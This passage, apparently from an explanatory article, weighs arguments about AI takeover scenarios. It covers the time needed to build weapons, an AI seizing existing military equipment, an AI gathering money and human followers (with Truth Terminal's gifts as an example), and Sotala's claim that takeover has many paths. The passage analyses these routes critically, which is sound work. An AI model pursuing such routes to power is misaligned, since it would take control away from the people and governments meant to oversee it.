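Elected leaders could use AI in a similar way, to watch their opponents and stay in office. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers it possible but unlikely that AI as capable as people will concentrate the world economy so much that democratic institutions break down. He thinks fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots have drawn attention away from this danger.

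### How well argued are the scenarios?

One critic of takeover scenarios says that writers often skip the practical difficulties. Developing weapons takes materials, factories and repeated tests as well as intelligence. The American F-35 fighter jet took about 15 years to get from initial design to large-scale production. If design work took a third of that time and an AI could do it instantly, about ten years of building and testing would remain. An AI might avoid this delay by taking over existing weapons, and Karnofsky expects people to give AIs control of some military equipment because doing so is useful.

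The same critic doubts that an AI could win the loyalty of large numbers of people. Leaders such as Napoleon relied on personal presence as well as intelligence, and an AI that hired a human to speak for it would depend on that person. Money would help, but a government could freeze it. However, the chatbot Truth Terminal received large gifts from strangers, so an AI may not need a charismatic human to attract support, although attracting gifts is much easier than persuading people to risk their lives.

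Sotala answers a related criticism, that takeover stories require a long series of events to go exactly right. He argues that there are several possible paths to takeover and people have to block all of them. This weakens the objection that one particular story is unlikely, but each path still needs its own evidence. Ten independent paths, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would together give only about a 1% chance.
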